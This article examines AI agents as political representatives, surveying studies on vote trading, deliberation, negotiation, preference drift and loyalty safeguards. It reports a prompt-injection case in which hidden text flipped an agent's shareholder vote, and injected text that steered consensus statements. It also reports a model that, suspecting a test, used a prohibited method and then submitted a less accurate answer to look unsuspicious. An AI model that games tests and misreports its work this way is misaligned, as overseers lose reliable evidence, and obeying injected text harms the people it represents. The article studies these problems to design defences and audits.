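The week after training its agents, Hall's class let them trade votes. Free Systems explains that each agent got 100 tokens and voted on the three shareholder proposals that had divided the class most. Agents could make public statements and offer tokens for votes. Once an agent accepted a deal, the software cast the promised vote, whatever the agent wrote later. Students could read their own agent's reasoning on a private screen but couldn't intervene.

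One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared least about, then spent the tokens on the other two. The student finished with the most tokens in the class and said this was what he would have wanted. Hall and his colleagues say it may have been a fluke. With 30 agents trading in different ways, at least one was likely to appear skilled by chance.

Another agent voted against its student on all three proposals, made no deals and gave no clear reason. This looks like a breakdown in bargaining, but it may have a simpler cause. The agents had matched their students on only 62% of votes before they entered the chamber. If each agent had a 38% chance of getting any vote wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one agent in 30 getting all three wrong would be

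1 − (1 − 0.38³)³⁰ ≈ 82%

So the class would probably have seen such an agent even if nobody had bargained.

It is harder to explain why one agent switched sides on the proposal its student cared about most, and each possible cause would need a different fix. The student suspected that she hadn't given the agent enough personality to defend her position under pressure. It may also have accepted a deal without considering how much the vote mattered to her, or misread its prompt, which by then contained the full history of the session.

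The most common oddity was that agents paid others that were already voting their way. If 18 of 30 agents support a proposal, paying one of the 18 doesn't normally change the result. The political scientists Tim Groseclose and James Snyder showed in 1996 that it can still make sense to pay more than a bare majority, including some supporters, so that a rival can't cheaply buy the majority back. But several students who watched the class's payments saw no coherent plan in them.

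The tokens may have been part of the problem, because they had no use outside the chamber. One agent collected tokens by selling its vote on every proposal, which was a poor way to represent anyone. Hall and his colleagues concluded that agents need stakes that matter. They also don't know which of their design choices, such as the number of proposals, the supply of tokens, and how often the software asked agents to act, shaped the results.

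### The constitution that kept growing

In an earlier experiment, Hall gave a group of Claude agents different goals and personalities, and a fixed pool of tokens to divide each session. He set the goals so that the agents' total demands exceeded the pool, which forced them to compromise. He also encouraged them to write their own constitution as they went.

After twelve sessions, the constitution had grown from under 200 words to almost 10,000. The agents spent nearly all their time in full session on procedural amendments and passed little policy. Their language had become so dense that they raised concerns in their debates about having created loopholes they could no longer track.

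Human legislatures also accumulate procedure, but their members get tired and have voters who want practical results. Hall's agents could draft another clause with almost no effort, and he had invited them to design the rules. A limit on the constitution's length, or a charge in tokens for each amendment, might have kept procedure from accumulating, but we can't tell from one chamber with no others under different rules to compare it with.

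### Deliberating over a budget

Anthis and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, ran into the opposite problem with their AI representatives, which they call "pluralistic agents". In a first experiment, groups of five agents, each representing a fictional American, drafted rules for swarms of AI agents. All 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed, and 916 of the resulting sets of rules required a human to approve some kinds of action.

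A list of rules can include everyone's favourite, so nobody has to give anything up. The researchers therefore had the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities. On privacy, for example, money could go towards requiring companies to get consent for using personal data, limiting government surveillance, collecting less data, or paying people for their data. After each round, a separate AI model wrote a draft budget. The agents could argue but couldn't make binding deals, because they had no power to accept or reject a proposal on anyone's behalf.

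The researchers measured an agent's influence by how close the final budget was to the one its principal wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ Σ |pₖ − gₖ|

Here pₖ is the percentage the principal would give to priority k, and gₖ is the percentage the group gave it. If the principal wanted 60, 30, 10 and 0, and the group chose 40, 30, 20 and 10, the differences add up to 40 and the similarity is 80.

The results come from 5,947 simulated discussions, after the researchers dropped 53 in which models refused to discuss biological research. The researchers randomly varied the instructions the fictional principals gave their agents. Agents had more influence when told to write longer messages, to be less cooperative, or to state their principal's preferred percentages. Honest percentages worked better than exaggerated ones. Agents that spoke later in each round also did better. Whether an agent argued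 from logic or from emotion made no clear difference.

Influence also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least. GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were too close to rank.

In a second set of 6,000 discussions, which used only Google's Gemini models, the average similarity between a principal's preferred budget and her own group's was 74.99, compared with 68.77 for other groups discussing the same topic. Having an agent in the discussion therefore raised similarity by about 6.2 points.

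| Change, with Gemini models | Gain in similarity |
|---|---|
| Writing 100 words per message instead of 5 | about 3.4 |
| Least cooperative setting instead of most | about 3.1 |
| Stating the principal's percentages | 2.5 |
| Speaking fifth instead of first | 1.8 |
| Most influential Gemini model instead of least | 1.3 |

The top two figures hold only if the effect is steady across the whole range. Telling an agent to write at length gave more than half the advantage of having an agent at all, and message length is a poor basis for distributing political influence. If every resident gave the same instruction, most of the advantage would presumably disappear and the discussion would be longer. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent may speak, though they haven't tested this. A builder could also set a fixed message length and rotate the speaking order.

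The study's 746 American participants each tried three processes in random order. In one, they joined the discussion themselves. In another, an agent interviewed them and spoke for them. In the third, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. They rated these processes 7.6, 6.9 and 6.1, respectively, on a scale from 1 to 10.

The study's summary says that agents recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct discussion. That figure comes from a questionnaire people filled in after each process. The ratings out of 10 give a lower one:

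(6.9 − 6.1) / (7.6 − 6.1) ≈ 53%

Agents recovered 58% of the gap when measured by the study's standardised effects instead of the raw averages. They recovered only 40% on ratings that people gave while each process was under way. They did best on questions about whether the process was fair, recovering 82%.

"Direct discussion" also meant one person among four AI agents playing fictional people, and some participants found it hard to keep up with them. Nobody in the study tried a discussion with other residents, so the 7.6 isn't a rating of that. When the researchers asked people to compare agents with a discussion among humans, opinion split evenly.

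Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately, but one felt that theirs had been "steamrolled". People with less cooperative agents were more favorable to being represented, relative to speaking for themselves. This gives companies a reason to sell stubborn agents, although a city where most residents used them might agree on very little. About 80% of participants were at least moderately worried that others could manipulate the system.

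### Opinions written while the user is away

On Low and colleagues' public platform, Habermolt, people can leave their agents to deliberate for them. They report 140 deliberations involving 159 agents. At intervals the user sets, an agent looks through the open topics, joins those for which it judges its notes about the user to be good enough, and writes an opinion. It can also propose a statement for the whole group. All the agents rank the proposed statements, and the software picks a winner using the Schulze method.

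People can join at any time, so new statements keep arriving after some agents have ranked the old ones. The software puts each new statement in the middle of every existing ranking until the agent updates it. No agent seems to have submitted a second ranking, so a good compromise that arrived late would have stayed in the middle of the early agents' lists. Having agents rank everything again before the result counts could fix this.

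In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote unprompted began with "Technical safety governance is". Almost all of these agents had substantial notes about their users. Longer notes didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive.

Users can edit anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them the action most likely to have misrepresented them. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the platform revised an opinion. The rest may have been satisfied, but many probably never looked. Correcting an agent's notes does not change the opinions it has already submitted elsewhere, so the more an agent submits, the more its user has to correct.

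The winning statements were also vague. Two AI judges rated how much a policymaker could do with them, from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy, and gave averages of 2.2 and 1.5. When a single model read all the opinions and was told to be specific, its statements averaged 3.9 and 2.9. One judge found that these statements represented the agents much less well, but the other disagreed, so the effect of specificity on representation is uncertain. Habermolt's agents never bargain directly, and they can't offer each other anything in return for a specific commitment.

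### How debate can pull agents together

Agents that do talk directly may end up agreeing for the wrong reason. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Taubenfeld and colleagues, in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards their model's own views as a debate went on. (Agents can also drift during long work without any debate.)

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, explains how a small shared leaning can take over a group. She adapts a model that physicists use for magnets. Let m be the group's average position, from −1 if every agent opposes a proposal to +1 if every agent supports it. In the simplest version, the next round's average is

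m(next) = tanh[(J × m + h) / T]

J is how strongly agents follow each other, h is the leaning they share, and T is how random their answers are. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1.

Suppose J is 1, the agents start evenly divided, and their leaning h is only 0.05. If T is 0.5, support climbs to 98% after six rounds. If T is 2, it settles at about 52.5%. The shift from a small majority to near-unanimity comes when J/T passes 1, though in small groups it is gradual.

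Okawa tested the idea on groups of six to ten agents that chose investments or judged other models' answers. With little randomness, a shared leaning towards American shares became a consensus within one or two rounds. Either adding randomness or mixing different kinds of agents prevented this. She used older models and didn't test politics. Adding randomness is also an awkward remedy for AI representatives, because an agent that sometimes votes at random misrepresents someone. Mixing models is more promising, although the similar opinions on Habermolt suggest it may not be enough.

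The format of a debate can matter as much as the model's political leaning. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), agents playing Republicans changed their attitudes more than agents playing Democrats. The Republican agents moved towards Democratic positions when told that concluding remarks were next, but kept moving to the right when they weren't told.

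A builder can keep an agent's votes from drifting by fixing them in advance, as Gudiño-Rosero did by tying each Swiss lawmaker's agent to the lawmaker's recorded vote. But an agent with a fixed vote can't trade it. To allow bargaining, the builder would have to let the agent change its vote, but only as part of a deal that the principal's recorded priorities support.

### When one side has the better model

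An agent can also be faithful to its principal's wishes and still be outnegotiated. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with 69 of the company's employees, who let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week. Claude interviewed each person for under ten minutes, and nobody could intervene once trading began. In the market whose deals were honored, agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

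The company ran three more markets alongside it for comparison. In two of the four, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable. People with Opus made about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. When Opus sold an item in one market and Haiku sold the same item in the other, Opus got $3.64 more, in markets where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

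People didn't notice the difference. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect once Anthropic allowed for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. Uncooperative agents did have an advantage in Anthis and colleagues' study, but every budget discussion in that study ended in a budget, so they didn't risk ending up with nothing. A seller who refuses to compromise can lose the buyer.

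The participants were volunteers at one AI company, and losing a few dollars on a bicycle is a minor harm. In politics, a resident with a weak agent might lose a bus route in a package of 20 bills and be even less likely to notice, with no price to compare. A city could give every resident the same model, but the agents would then be more likely to share errors and leanings.

### Telling a bad design from a weak model

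Hall's class also ran its agents on Haiku 4.5, so some of their strange behaviour may be due to the model. To find out, a researcher has to change the chamber while keeping the model the same, then do the reverse.

Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, did the first half of this. Copies of one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, represented three groups. One representative asked for a plan, another chose a single plan to put to a vote, and all three had to agree or every group would get a fallback payoff. In one game, the plans were worth the following:

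| Plan | Proposer's group | Requester's group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Other compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The proposer offered the plan worth 77 points to its own group. The requester, who would have lost 9 points, voted no, and everyone got the fallback. Because the vote had to be unanimous, the proposer should have chosen the other compromise, which would have given its group 57 points and left everyone better off.

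Ali ran 60 such games twice with the same model, the same payoffs and the same reminder that all three votes were needed, but one version also showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan. With that change, agreements that helped everyone rose from 6 to 31. The proposer already had this information, so the missed agreements were partly due to how the game presented it.

But 31 out of 60 is about what choosing at random would have achieved, since two of the four plans helped everyone. A few lines of software could have discarded the plans that hurt someone and picked the best of the rest for the proposer. The agents were much better at judging offers than at proposing them. The voters made no mistakes, passing all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the requester rejected all 83 that would have hurt its group.

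The voting rule also matters. In an earlier set of games with GPT-4.1, 15 of 24 proposals where interests conflicted passed under majority rule, and all 15 came at some group's expense. Only two passed under unanimity, and both helped everyone. Unanimity gave the minority the protection that the third committee member lacked, but most of the possible gains were not realized.

People sometimes limit what an AI representative can gain for them. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. The same AI model suggested moves in one game, commented on people's own moves in another, and could play for them in a third. People liked the suggestions best (44%, against 19% for letting the AI play), but groups' total gains rose significantly only when the AI could play for them. In the other games, people often ignored or altered its better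 offers.

In a bargaining game played with chips, each chip has a known value to each player, so it is easy to tell when changing an offer was a mistake. Vote trades are harder to judge, because a resident who overrules her agent may know something that her profile leaves out. A developer could let her set limits and priorities beforehand, then have the agent bargain within them and check with her only if a deal comes close to a limit.

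Hall's class could be the starting point for similar tests. He and his colleagues suggest 20 more runs with deliberately varied settings. The table lists a test for each main failure.

| Failure | Change to make | Result that would point to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Paying supporters | Show agents how many votes a proposal lacks and whose votes could supply them | They still pay supporters, but a stronger model doesn't |
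| Unexplained reversals | Add priorities and limits to the profile, then replay the same moment | The agent still reverses |
| Endless procedure | Charge tokens for each amendment | Agents pay and carry on amending |
| Drift in debate | Repeat the profile before every turn | Positions still move, in a direction that depends on the model |
| Losing deals | Give both sides the same information about past deals | The weaker model still loses |

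As a further check, the researchers could give an ordinary program exactly the information an agent has and have it calculate the best available deal. If both fail, the agent lacked information, and a better model wouldn't help. With only yes and no answers, for example, no program could reliably find the tram and library trade. If only the agent fails, the problem is the model, and the builder might leave that calculation to the program.

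Each run of the chamber counts as one observation, regardless of the number of agents, because the agents respond to each other. Hall's class therefore produced one observation, not 30. Using simulated principals, who each assign a known number of points to every bill, would make runs easy to repeat. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), which studies agents that campaign for office and make private deals, varies eight features of its game in this way. For a vote-trading chamber, six features with two settings each would give 64 combinations. Running each combination ten times would produce 640 chambers, with 320 for each setting of every feature. That is enough to estimate, to within about eight percentage points, how much each feature affects how often agents find a good trade. One of the six features should be the model, so that researchers can see whether a better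 design helps weak models more than strong ones.

The next test would have to involve real residents bargaining over something they would receive, such as part of a neighbourhood budget. Asking them afterwards whether they were satisfied wouldn't be enough, since the people who did worse in Project Deal were satisfied too. Each resident should list her priorities and limits before the bargaining starts, and someone other than the builder should score every deal against that list.

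## Keeping an AI representative loyal to its principal

An agent that initially votes as its principal would may stop doing so within months. The views it expresses can shift as it works, outsiders can write proposals that mislead it, and the company behind its model can suddenly change the model. A match rate measured only once, before residents start using their agents, would not reflect any of these problems.

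### Views that shift with the work

Preference drift is a change in the views an AI agent expresses as it accumulates work and experience. Hall's lab tested for it in Free Systems' *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, published in February 2026. The researchers told each agent it was "Worker C" in a team of four and gave it a technical document to summarise. Half the agents had a manager who accepted their work quickly and gave clear feedback, while the other half had one who rejected adequate summaries five or six times without explaining what was wrong. They also varied the manager's tone, the division of pay, and whether poor performers risked being shut down and replaced.

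The study ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each agent then rated its agreement with political statements from 1 to 7. Agents that had done the repetitive work were more likely to question the legitimacy of the system, and the biggest change was on the statement that society needs radical restructuring. Pay and treatment made no large difference. Sonnet also became more supportive of redistribution and trade unions, but the other two models didn't.

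The average shift was only 2% to 5% of the scale, or between about a tenth and a third of a point. Free Systems argues that it is still meaningful because of its standardised size, which for Sonnet was −0.6:

d = (average after repetitive work − average after easy work) / standard deviation

If Sonnet's average fell by 0.3 points, a d of −0.6 implies a standard deviation of 0.5. A model tends to give similar answers when asked the same question many times, so even a small shift can produce a large d. A shift of 0.3 points wouldn't make an agent vote against a charge its principal firmly supports, but it could decide votes where her profile leaves the agent almost evenly split. It would also push votes in the same direction for every resident whose agent had done similar work.

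Starting a new session doesn't necessarily remove the drift. In a smaller follow-up, the researchers asked agents to write a note for a future instance of themselves. The notes rarely mentioned politics but almost always described the working conditions. New agents that read notes from agents given the repetitive job expressed less faith in the system, even though their own work was easy. Many real agents keep notes like these to improve at a task.

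Free Systems describes the agents as playing a role, since a model trained on human writing tends to produce what a person in that situation might write. It doesn't claim that they were conscious or had political convictions. The Indian news site The Wire objected to the headline, arguing that Marxism is a theory of capital and historical change and can't be reduced to complaints about overwork. A bigger limitation for a builder is that the agents had no principal. The experiment recorded what they said about politics in general, so it can't show whether a written profile would have kept their votes steady. Nobody outside the lab seems to have repeated the experiment.

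Related studies suggest that a builder can't predict which way an agent will drift. In *Physics of Agents* (2026), groups of small models discussed political statements for eight rounds. The share of groups leaning right rose from 75% to 96% with one Google model and from 30% to 37% with GPT-4o-mini, but hardly changed with a Llama model. GPT-4o-mini leaned left at first and still moved right, so correcting for a model's initial slant could make its drift worse.

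Stored notes can also change what an agent reads before it forms a view. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) gave six models a memory identifying the user as a Republican, and the first three sources they cited shifted to the right. The shift was equivalent to replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about a fifth of answers, and it was statistically clear for only two models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A memory identifying the user as a Democrat had a much smaller effect, possibly because the sources already leaned left. A Republican might welcome the shift, but her agent would then judge the car charge on evidence selected to suit her party.

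The principal's views can drift too. *BeliefShift* (2026) tested models over 68,160 sessions, grouped into 2,400 long histories, and every model did worst on politics. It warns that a model can gradually move a user's political views without the user noticing. A match rate can't detect this, because it goes up when the principal adopts her agent's opinion.

A builder can limit drift by reloading the approved profile before every vote and keeping the agent's working notes in a separate file. The notes could record that the transport committee meets on Tuesdays, but only the resident could change what the profile says about her values. The builder can also test for drift each month by having a copy of the agent, with all its current notes, vote on the same 40 old proposals. If an agent with no drift changes 5% of these votes by chance, an alarm set at six or more changed votes would go off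 by mistake in about 1.4% of checks. If drift raised the rate to 20%, a single check would catch it 84% of the time.

### Proposals written to mislead an agent

An agent has to read text written by people who want its vote and may try to manipulate it. Hall tested this danger on an agent he had built to advise him on shareholder votes, using Claude Opus 4.5 and a description of his views on how companies should be run. As Free Systems recounts, he asked it about a proposal that Microsoft report on human rights risks in its AI systems. It advised him to vote no, for reasons he recognised as his own. He then added false claims about the proposal's backers in text the model could read but a person couldn't see, and the agent switched to yes. Hall says advanced models often, but not always, detect this trick.

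His second system, which copied the voting principles of the advisory firm ISS, was harder to manipulate. Rewording proposals often changed the same model's recommendations when it had no such principles, but Hall flipped the ISS version on only one proposal, which asked Disney for a report on its diversity programmes. To do so, he had to add a section presenting the idea as one that major investors supported. His later essay on political superintelligence overstates this result when it says that recommendations are "easy to flip" with small changes of wording. The experiment gives some reason to think that a detailed profile protects an agent from manipulation as well as informing it.

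Gudiño-Rosero and his colleagues studied attacks on a different target, the models that write a group's consensus statement. They took opinions that people in Britain had written for the Habermas Machine experiments and had seven recent models summarise a few people's opinions at a time. They then replaced one person's opinion with text designed to steer the model. When the text pushed for a policy, 79% of ambiguous statements and 58% of opposing ones changed to support it. When the text pushed against a policy, 49% of ambiguous statements and 35% of favourable ones changed to oppose it.

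Evenly divided groups were therefore the easiest to manipulate, and they are also where one person's influence matters most. Text that resembled instructions worked better than emotional appeals or invented statistics, which suggests that the models were confusing participants' words with their operator's commands. Gudiño-Rosero also found that in nearly all the models, attacks succeeded more often when they favoured the positions of right-wing unionist parties than those of left-wing pro-independence parties.

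The researchers added three defences, one at a time, to a small Llama model.

| Defences in place | Statements whose position shifted |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A second model deletes suspected attacks | 47.7% |
| Software also reduces each opinion to a position and short reasons | 41.6% |
| Training also teaches the model to count positions before writing | 20.2% |

The second model caught 99.3% of the attacks and deleted no genuine opinions, but this removed less than a fifth of the shifts. The remaining shifts probably happened largely because the model was bad at working out what the majority thought, even from honest opinions. Training it to count helped much more. The full set of defences also changed the position of about 15% of statements when nobody was attacking. The attacks were simple, and Gudiño-Rosero points out that once a detector is public, attackers can practise against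 it until an attack gets through.

For the car charge, a builder could separate reading from voting. One model would read the proposal and fill in a fixed form covering what drivers would pay, at what hours, and who would be exempt. It could not see residents' profiles or vote. The voting agent would see only the form, which would have no space for claims about who supports the charge. An attacker could still try to corrupt the form, but residents and journalists could check one public form far more easily than 100,000 private decisions. Hall also recommends warning users when small wording changes alter an agent's advice, and an agent could treat such a warning as a reason to ask its principal.

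### One wording, many votes

A misleading leaflet persuades some voters and annoys others, but agents that run on the same model share that model's weaknesses, so wording that misleads one is likely to mislead many. Although their profiles will protect some agents, an attacker needs only enough votes to change the result.

Suppose 45% of residents support the charge and 55% oppose it. Let s be the share of residents whose agents use one particular model, spread evenly between the two sides, and let f be the share of that model's opposing votes that a new wording flips. The vote for the charge becomes

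45% + (55% × s × f)

which passes 50% when s × f is above 1/11, or about 9%. If the whole city uses one model, the wording has to flip just over 9% of the opponents' agents. If the model has 40% of the city, it has to flip 23% of the opponents' agents that use it. With ten equally popular models and a wording that works on only one of them, it has to flip 91%.

An attacker can also privately test 5,000 versions of a proposal on a copy of a model and submit the best. A campaign can't do the same with leaflets and a group of voters, because the voters would remember the earlier versions. Free Systems describes a hypothetical Californian housing measure in 2028 whose drafters have tested it this way, at a time when 40% of voters use AI to help them decide. Hall expects that if three systems came to control most shareholder votes, campaigners would study those systems instead of persuading shareholders.

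Using several models helps only if the same manipulative wording doesn't work on all of them. The city could measure this by paying an outside team to try to manipulate the agents before they vote on anything binding. If the team's best wording switched 6% of all votes to yes, a proposal that passed with less than 56% might have failed without manipulation. The city could let residents decide for themselves when a result is that close.

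### A complaint against the company

Suppose a resident learns that the company behind her agent's model has leaked her political profile, and she tells the agent to file a complaint with the regulator. Hall raises such a complaint only as a thought experiment, in an essay for Free Systems. If the agent openly refused, the harm would be limited, because she would notice and write the complaint herself. But she might never notice if the agent left out her best evidence or described the leak as a minor technical fault.

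A tester could look for this by having the models of two companies, A and B, write complaints about the same leak, naming company A in half of them and company B in the other half. Lawyers would score the complaints without knowing which model wrote them. Then

own-company penalty = ½ [(A's model on B) + (B's model on A) − (A's model on A) − (B's model on B)]

If A's model scores 8 out of 10 against B and 6 against A, while B's model scores 7 against A and 6 against B, the penalty is 1.5 points. Using both models lets the formula cancel out differences in how well the models write and in how easy each company is to complain about.

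*Designing Loyalty*, an August 2026 brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), distinguishes the developer, which trains the model, from the deployer, which turns it into a product. These may be two different companies. Either could steer an agent towards its own interests, and the brief says that no rules or standard mechanisms require them to disclose conflicts of interest. For example, the app that carries a resident's vote on the car charge might belong to a firm that also sells parking.

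### What the companies' rules bind

Anthropic publishes the principles for its models in a constitution, and OpenAI publishes its own in the Model Spec. *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution*, written in a personal capacity by a member of OpenAI's alignment team, describes the Model Spec as a collection of principles and rules, each with a specific authority. Anthropic's constitution is meant to describe what "constitutes" Claude, so it is closer to an account of a character. A resident might prefer the Model Spec's approach because they could more easily look up whose instructions prevail in a conflict. Anthropic's approach may give the model more guidance in situations that no rule covers.

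Both documents are addressed to the model, and the companies remain free to rewrite them. Company employees write most of the text, with some outside consultation, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026) notes that under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should resist illegitimate concentrations of power, including by Anthropic. But Anthropic could train a new version of Claude to regard anything Anthropic does as legitimate.

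Hall compares these companies to Frederick the Great, the Prussian king who favoured religious tolerance and opposed torture but left no institutions to bind his successors. A resident who trusts a company's current managers takes the same risk, because those managers may leave or another company may buy the business.

The companies have reasonable replies. They need to change their models quickly so that they can fix a vulnerability the day it is found, although the same power would let them weaken a complaint. They also have good reason to refuse some instructions, because an agent that was completely loyal to its principal would help her intimidate a councillor. If only one company accepts restrictions, it may lose business to the others. And Anthropic has experimented with its own governance by creating a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is eventually supposed to choose most of its board.

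Outsiders have also had some influence. Free Systems reports that Anthropic adopted Hall's test of whether models would assist with authoritarian requests, though Hall adds that the head of an AI company could always get around a model's safeguards. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review article, credits Anthropic with resisting a government more forcefully than any other major AI company, in a dispute over military uses of Claude. But it argues that such questions shouldn't depend on the "moral fortitude of a single CEO".

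### Making disloyalty expensive

Free Systems draws on the economic historians Douglass North and Barry Weingast, who studied why lenders came to trust the English Crown after the revolution of 1688. Earlier kings had often changed the terms of their loans. After the revolution, the Crown needed Parliament's agreement to do so, and Parliament could credibly threaten to remove a king who cheated. North and Weingast call this kind of arrangement self-enforcing, because the people it binds do better by keeping to it.

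The same reasoning applies to a company that could gain g by interfering with its users' agents. If p is the chance that somebody catches it and L is what it would then lose, interference doesn't pay when

g < p × L

Suppose that quietly weakening complaints would save a company £1 million and getting caught would cost it £5 million. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected loss is £500,000, so the company gains by cheating. With a 50% chance, the expected loss is £2.5 million, so it doesn't. Legal duties mainly increase the loss from getting caught, and technical checks increase the chance of detection.

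The best-developed legal proposal is to treat companies that supply agents as fiduciaries. Benthall and Shekman, in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, define a fiduciary as a trusted agent with a legal duty to act with loyalty and care towards a principal. An agent would fail in care if it missed the deadline for the resident's complaint, and in loyalty if it softened the complaint to protect its developer. Stanford HAI wants both developers and deployers to have these duties, particularly in areas such as finance and healthcare. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* argues that businesses would benefit too, because clear standards of loyalty and disclosure would make the risks of offering an agent manageable.

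A court would need evidence of what the agent did, and *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) develops a legal test based on loyalty that outsiders can observe. Politics raises a conflict of interest that shopping doesn't, because a popular AI company would represent both supporters and opponents of the car charge. A law firm wouldn't normally act for both sides in a dispute. The company would have to keep their profiles strictly separate, so that no agent could learn how far its opponent was willing to compromise. A lawsuit would also come after the vote, and it is hard to say what a resident has lost when a council adopts the wrong bus timetable.

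Residents could avoid relying on a company's promises by controlling their own agents. Gudiño-Rosero argues that citizens should control the model, the code, the data and the computers their agents run on, and he mentions Apertus, a model from two Swiss universities, as a step in that direction. A company couldn't secretly change a model stored on a resident's machine. But the resident would have to install security fixes herself, and her agent might be weaker than other people's, a disadvantage the sellers in Project Deal didn't notice. A cooperative or a library could run agents for its members, if they trusted it more than an AI company. Gudiño-Rosero also suggests collecting less personal data, since a detailed record of someone's political views would help anyone who wanted to monitor or manipulate them.

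Verifiable execution would let a resident run her agent on a company's computers and check which version is running. The agent runs in an isolated part of a computer chip, called a trusted execution environment, which the computer's owner can't normally read or alter. Before the vote, the chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software and model running there. The resident's phone compares this with the fingerprint of the version that outside testers approved. If the company has changed even one number in the model, the fingerprints differ and the phone withholds her vote.

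Free Systems has built a small demonstration in which three agents in sealed environments commit to their forecasts before they can see each other's. Its builder says it "kinda works" and is now looking at what happens when somebody corrupts the data the agents rely on, which sealing doesn't prevent. A matching fingerprint also proves only that the chip ran the approved model, which could still have a bias towards the developer that the testers missed.

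Someone therefore has to decide which versions to approve. Hall suggests that Anthropic set up an outside board of five to seven members with a contractual right to see its safety evaluations and internal deliberations. The board could delay any release by 90 days for an independent review, by its own vote or after a petition from employees. Hall designed the board to prevent dictatorship, but the same powers could protect AI representatives. The delay would need an exception for urgent security fixes, which could take effect immediately and be reviewed afterwards. Otherwise, a known attack might keep working for three months. Hall admits that no outside body yet has the technical competence to evaluate the most advanced models.

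Hall proposes conditional commitments, under which Anthropic would let outside reviewers halt its releases only if OpenAI and Google DeepMind accepted the equivalent. Each company could sign without risking a disadvantage, but any one of them could block the scheme by not signing. A city can more simply use its contract to require the same review of every company that wants to supply AI representatives, so that none loses business to a less careful rival.

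### When a model suspects a test

All these remedies rely on tests, and a model may behave differently when it recognises one. Free Systems cites Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, which found that the model suspected a test in about 29% of evaluation transcripts. In one case it obtained an answer by a prohibited method, then submitted a less accurate one so the result wouldn't look suspicious. Hall's researchers say their agents sometimes detect tests too.

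The effect on assurance depends on which tests the model suspects. As with absolute limits, a tester would normally want 299 tests without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 1%. Suppose, as a worst case, that a model always behaves loyally when it suspects a test. If it suspects 29% of the tests, only 212 are informative, and the tester can rule out only failure rates above about 1.4%, which is a small loss. But a staged complaint against the model's own developer may look much more like a test than an ordinary question does. If the model suspects 95% of these complaints, about 15 informative tests remain, and a failure rate as high as 18% could go unnoticed.

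More realistic tests help, but a tester can't be sure they are realistic enough. It is better to inspect real work. Auditors could choose 299 votes at random after the agents had cast them, then compare each one with the resident's profile and the agent's record of its reasons. The agents couldn't tell in advance which votes the auditors would pick. Residents would have to consent, since the auditors would see their political views.

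Telling AI representatives that they are being monitored might even improve their behavior. A researcher at Free Systems is comparing models that receive no information about monitoring with models told that people will log, publish and review their reasoning. If the second group behaves better, a city could monitor every vote in the same way, so that the models would work under the conditions in which they were tested. This would work less well for private bargaining, where a published record would reveal what each resident was prepared to give up.

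### How much evidence is enough

An agent that casts a resident's vote needs stronger proof of loyalty than one that reminds her about meetings. The table lists what a city might require for each.

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Flagging meetings, drafting comments, casting advisory votes | Casting binding votes, bargaining over budgets, making legal complaints |
| Drift | Monthly replay of 40 old votes | Replay before each important vote, using the agent's current notes |
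| Wording | Advice stays the same when the builder rewords a proposal neutrally | An outside team attacks the agents, and close results go to residents |
| Control of the model | Company discloses conflicts of interest and announces every change | Sealed hardware confirms the approved version, and outsiders review changes before release |
| Legal duty | Ordinary consumer law | Fiduciary duty on both developer and deployer |
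| Checks on real work | The resident can read and correct everything her agent sends | Independent auditors inspect 299 randomly chosen votes a year |

A city could meet most of the low-stakes requirements now, because they need little more than good records and an honest supplier. The high-stakes requirements include a reviewing body with skills that Hall says nobody yet has, and sealed systems that he and his colleagues have tried only on a small scale. One high-stakes safeguard is already easy to provide, though. When a resident wants to complain about the company that makes her agent's model, the software can give the task to a competitor's model.

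## How much political authority to give AI systems

An AI system can greatly influence a city without having any authority over it. If an AI adviser recommends a charge on cars, the council can ignore the advice. The system gains authority when its choices take effect without anyone's approval, and final authority when nobody can reverse them. Handover means giving AI systems final authority over political decisions, in the belief that this serves people.

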